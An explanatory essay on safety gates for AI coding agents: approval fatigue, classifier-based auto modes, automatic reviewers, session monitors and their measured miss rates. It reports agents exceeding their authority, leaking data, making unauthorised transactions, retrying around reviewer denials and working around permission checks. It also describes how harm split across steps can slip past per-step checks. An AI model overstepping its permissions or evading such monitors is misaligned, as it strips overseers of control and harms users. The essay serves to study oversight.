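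Changing models also wastes work. A model normally stores its calculations on the earlier conversation so it doesn't have to repeat them at every step. A different model can't reuse them, so it has to process the whole conversation again. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, customers get a credit for this extra processing. The credit doesn't cover mistakes the second model makes if it misunderstands a half-finished repair. If Fable has edited three of the five payment files when the gate fires, Opus has to work out from the conversation what Fable intended for the other two.

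An action gate can make false positives less disruptive by blocking one step and letting the agent try another way. The same model continues with the same plan, so a mistaken block usually causes only a retry.

### Why approval prompts stop working

Early coding agents gated actions by asking the user to approve each one, but users approve almost everything. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August it put the figure at 97%. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports a rate of 97.1% in a week of sessions with Amazon's coding agent.

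Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading them. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, which suggests they look at plans more closely than commands. But people can reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, so the two rates measure somewhat different things.

Better evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved and let through six that they had blocked.

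The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain the drop, but the people who got through that many prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The experiment shows how weak routine approvals can be. It probably exaggerates how careless people are with their own systems, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than an engineer with a real customer database.

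If attention falls with each prompt, asking about harmless steps makes the important prompts less useful. Suppose 1% of the agent's deployments would cause a $20,000 loss, and each approval takes $15 of an engineer's time. An engineer who catches 17% of the bad deployments prevents an average of $34 in losses per deployment. One who catches 5% prevents only $10, which is less than the approval costs. The engineer should see few prompts before the one about deployment.

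Many users turn permission prompts off, and prompting them too often can lead them to do so. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and Giri and Raina report that 13.4% of Kiro sessions did.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode, which Anthropic described in March 2026, replaces many of these prompts with a classifier. An action goes through these steps:

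1. File reads, searches and other actions that can't change anything run immediately, as do actions the user has specifically allowed. Auto mode suspends any permission broad enough to let arbitrary code run, such as one that allows every Python command.
2. Edits inside the project folder also run immediately, because the user can review and reverse them later.
3. Everything else goes to a two-stage cascade. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it flags the action, the second stage reasons about it before deciding.
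4. If the second stage blocks the action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system asks the user.

The default rules block actions that permanently destroy data, send internal data outside, weaken security or bypass review. They cover production deployments, so the agent fixing the payment bug couldn't deploy its repair just because that was the natural next step.

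Anthropic published error rates for the first stage alone and for the full system:

| Test | First stage alone | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, from 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that overstepped and got through (52 cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Simulated data leaks that got through (1,000 cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but also clears some actions that the first stage had correctly flagged. The 17% miss rate comes from about nine of 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but treated a vague request as permission. For example, it might detect that an action would overwrite a project's history but treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as authorisation. Anthropic hadn't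 found a fix that was worth its side effects.

If a gate mistakenly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a task with 200 such actions would average 0.8 mistaken blocks, and about 55% of these tasks would have at least one if the errors were independent. That many blocks would be intolerable if each one ended the task. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that roughly 10% of sessions in one customer's analysis had a denial, including correct denials. Many sessions are shorter than 200 actions.

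In later tests, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the environment, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement held on attacks that Anthropic hadn't received in advance. The 7% and the earlier 17% can't be compared directly, because an artificial attack may be easier to recognise than a helpful agent going slightly too far.

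Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. The comparison is limited because a model graded the harm and users chose their own modes and tasks. They may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make manual approval look worse than it is.

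In another test, Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injections ten times each. None succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. But only about 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks off, so the models resisted nearly all the attacks on their own. Automatic review made a larger difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, reducing the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. Anthropic commissioned the comparison, and OpenAI had updated its reviewer by the time the results came out.

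Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans on August 14, and announced in October that it would extend the mode to most Claude apps. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. An engineer who followed this advice would read the payment fix before deploying it, even in auto mode.

### OpenAI's confirmations

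OpenAI trained the model behind ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, to ask the user itself before it affected the outside world, for instance by completing a purchase or sending an email. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the agent asked in 91% of the cases where it should have, which OpenAI considered an underestimate. For financial transactions and changes to document permissions, the rate was 100%. On sensitive sites, such as the user's bank, the agent also paused if the user became inactive or left the conversation.

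The agent was supposed to refuse some actions outright, including transfers between financial accounts. It refused in 89% of tests involving high-stakes financial tasks. It asked before purchases more reliably than it refused transfers, though the tests differed.

OpenAI's newer agents get a written confirmation policy that lists when they must stop and ask. OpenAI tested models with and without it in simulated workplaces, using ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions to provoke mistakes. The figures are the percentage of tests with a harmful or unauthorised outcome:

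| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol without policy | Sol with policy | GPT-6 Astra without policy | Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy helped Sol much more than Astra, but Astra without the policy still did better than Sol with it. The policy also reduced unauthorised transactions more than data leaks. A likely reason is that a purchase has an obvious final moment to ask, whereas an agent can leak data while doing something routine, such as pasting a customer's details into a form.

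OpenAI says that in Codex, its coding tool, Astra can ask a question and keep doing work that doesn't depend on the answer. If the user doesn't reply, it makes reasonable assumptions about minor matters but waits for an answer before making consequential decisions. The agent fixing the payment bug could write more tests while waiting for permission to deploy.

Codex also has an automatic reviewer. Most actions run in a sandbox, an isolated area where the agent can edit certain files but can't reach the internet. If the agent needs to act outside the sandbox, a second agent reviews the request. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists the actions this reviewer should deny, including destructive ones "with significant risk of irreversible damage".

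*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how automatic review reduces interruptions, using 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped to ask the user, who was therefore interrupted three times instead of 720.

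In tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer can be misled and can't detect harm that an agent does entirely within the sandbox. The safeguard also depends on the agent accepting the reviewer's decision. In a later test by OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a denial in 5% of runs, usually by attempting something similar, while Astra never did.

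### Levels of autonomy

Several companies now offer similar levels of autonomy. The levels differ mainly in who checks a risky action. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six modes for Claude Code, three of which correspond to the levels below. GitHub (2026) made its version of the middle level generally available in October 2026, and Kiro did the same in November.

| Who checks a risky action | Claude Code | Codex | GitHub Copilot | Kiro |
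|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user | Manual | Default | Manual | Ordinary prompts |
| A second model | Auto | Auto-review | Assisted | Approve for me |
| Nobody | Bypass permissions | Full access | Allow all | Trust all tools |

The middle levels differ in how they handle actions that the second model doesn't rate as clearly safe. GitHub's model runs clearly safe requests and sends the rest to the user. Kiro's can also block an action, and it asks the user only about unclear cases. In a week of internal use, permission rules decided about 70% of Kiro's actions and the model reviewed the other 30%. It sent about 2% of those to the user and blocked under 1%, according to Giri and Raina. These figures measure convenience, and Amazon didn't publish how many dangerous actions the model missed.

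Claude Code's other modes are more specialised. One lets the agent edit files freely but not run most other commands, and another has it plan before changing anything. A third denies every action that would normally need the user's approval, which suits unattended automated jobs.

An agent may need freedom for some actions and supervision for others, so users can add rules for particular actions instead of relying on a single level for the whole session. In Claude Code, a rule that forbids an action applies even when the user has bypassed ordinary permissions. The shop could use auto mode for the payment fix and still require approval for every deployment.

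Trębacz and colleagues propose a longer-term goal of trusting agents with the same permissions as employees. Most companies trust an employee with some actions and not others. An engineer may be allowed to change the payment code but need a colleague's approval to deploy it, and have no authority to issue refunds. An agent would need similar limits, as well as a limit on speed, since it could issue thousands of refunds before anybody noticed a mistake.

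### Harm spread over many steps

Suppose the agent wrongly decides that 30 customers are each owed $400. Every refund is below the $500 limit, so a gate that checks each refund separately lets all 30 through, and the shop loses $12,000. A limit of $2,000 per task would stop the sixth refund. This limit doesn't need a classifier, but the system has to keep a running total.

Many kinds of harm can't be tracked by counting toward a total. An attacker might ask an agent to list a company's servers, look up their software, read about known flaws and write a test program. System administrators do each of these things too. Suppose each of ten steps is twice as common in attacks as in ordinary work, and 1 task in 100,000 is an attack. After one such step, the chance of an attack is still only about 1 in 50,000. If the steps were independent evidence, all ten together would raise the odds by a factor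 of 2^10, or 1,024, making the chance about 1%. A gate that stops anything with more than a 0.1% chance of being an attack would allow every step if applied to each one separately, but would stop the session if applied to all ten together. In reality the steps aren't independent, because an administrator who does the first often does the second, so the evidence would grow more slowly.

Delegation can also hide the context that makes a step suspicious. When one agent gives work to another, the second receives the instruction as if it came from the user, so everything in it looks authorised. Anthropic therefore checks the instruction before the handover, while it is still clear that an agent wrote it. When the second agent finishes, the classifier reviews the agent's full list of actions in case something the agent read has hijacked it.

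OpenAI monitors whole sessions for GPT-6 Astra. A separate system reviews the agent's reasoning, actions and conversation for signs that the agent has gone beyond what the user wanted. It can pause the session, and in some products the user can then review what happened and decide whether to resume. Because the monitor runs alongside the agent, it doesn't delay every step, but OpenAI acknowledges that harm can occur before it intervenes. It might detect the pattern of refunds only after the agent has paid ten customers, so a sensible system would also run a check before each irreversible action.

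The monitor also has to link the steps that belong together. Some requests from outside software arrive without anything that connects them to earlier ones, so OpenAI's system can check each request but can't reconstruct the session or pause it automatically. An attacker can also split a project across sessions. OpenAI looks for repeated attempts by the same account and can respond with stricter limits, extra monitoring or a ban.

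Longer-lived agents make it harder to keep track of what the user has authorised. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced "dots", always-on agents that handle recurring work across email, Slack and other services. In one test, a dot completed an initial task, several related tasks and then a final one, while its permissions often changed without the user saying so. It moderately exceeded its authority in 8.6% of runs with five tasks in between, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. The lapses included carrying information from one task into another, but OpenAI found no severe breaches. Dots did better when a permission changed explicitly partway through a task, passing all 17 such tests. This suggests a gate should restate the agent's permissions when a new task begins, so that the agent doesn't have to infer them from a long history.

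Agents can also interfere with the gates. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports rare cases of the model working around permission checks.

### Will gates narrow or widen?

Gates may narrow as developers collect evidence that agents act safely. An approval gate is well suited to collecting this evidence because approved actions run and the developer can observe the results. If 3,000 approved deployments cause no serious failures, the failure rate is probably below 0.1%. At $20,000 per failure, the expected loss would be no more than $20 per deployment. Reviewing a deployment would take $15 of an engineer's time and save at most $10 if the engineer caught half of the failures, so the shop could reasonably let the agent deploy on its own.

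Recent changes partly fit this expectation. Auto mode went from an option to a default within five months, and Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology gate over the summer. But a safety record describes a particular model doing a particular kind of work. Anthropic released three versions of Fable between June and November 2026, and a good record for one doesn't guarantee that the next will behave as well, especially if it can do things its predecessor couldn't.

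The other expectation is that gates will widen because new capabilities bring new risks. For example, Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking. OpenAI extended its session monitoring to nearly all of Astra's work with tools after concluding that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Some areas of AI development now have gates too.

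If newer models and gates blocked fewer harmless actions but still caught the same share of attacks that the developers had never seen, that would be evidence for narrowing. Evidence for widening would be new domains passing developers' danger thresholds, or serious incidents in work that no gate covered. Both trends could continue together, with each gate stopping fewer harmless requests while the number of gated domains grows.

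How far a developer can narrow a gate also depends on the worst action it might let through. A few thousand successful refunds or deployments can justify more freedom for an ordinary business agent. For an action that could cause a catastrophe, a developer might want a failure rate below 1 in 10 million. Showing that from experience alone would take about 30 million attempts without a failure.
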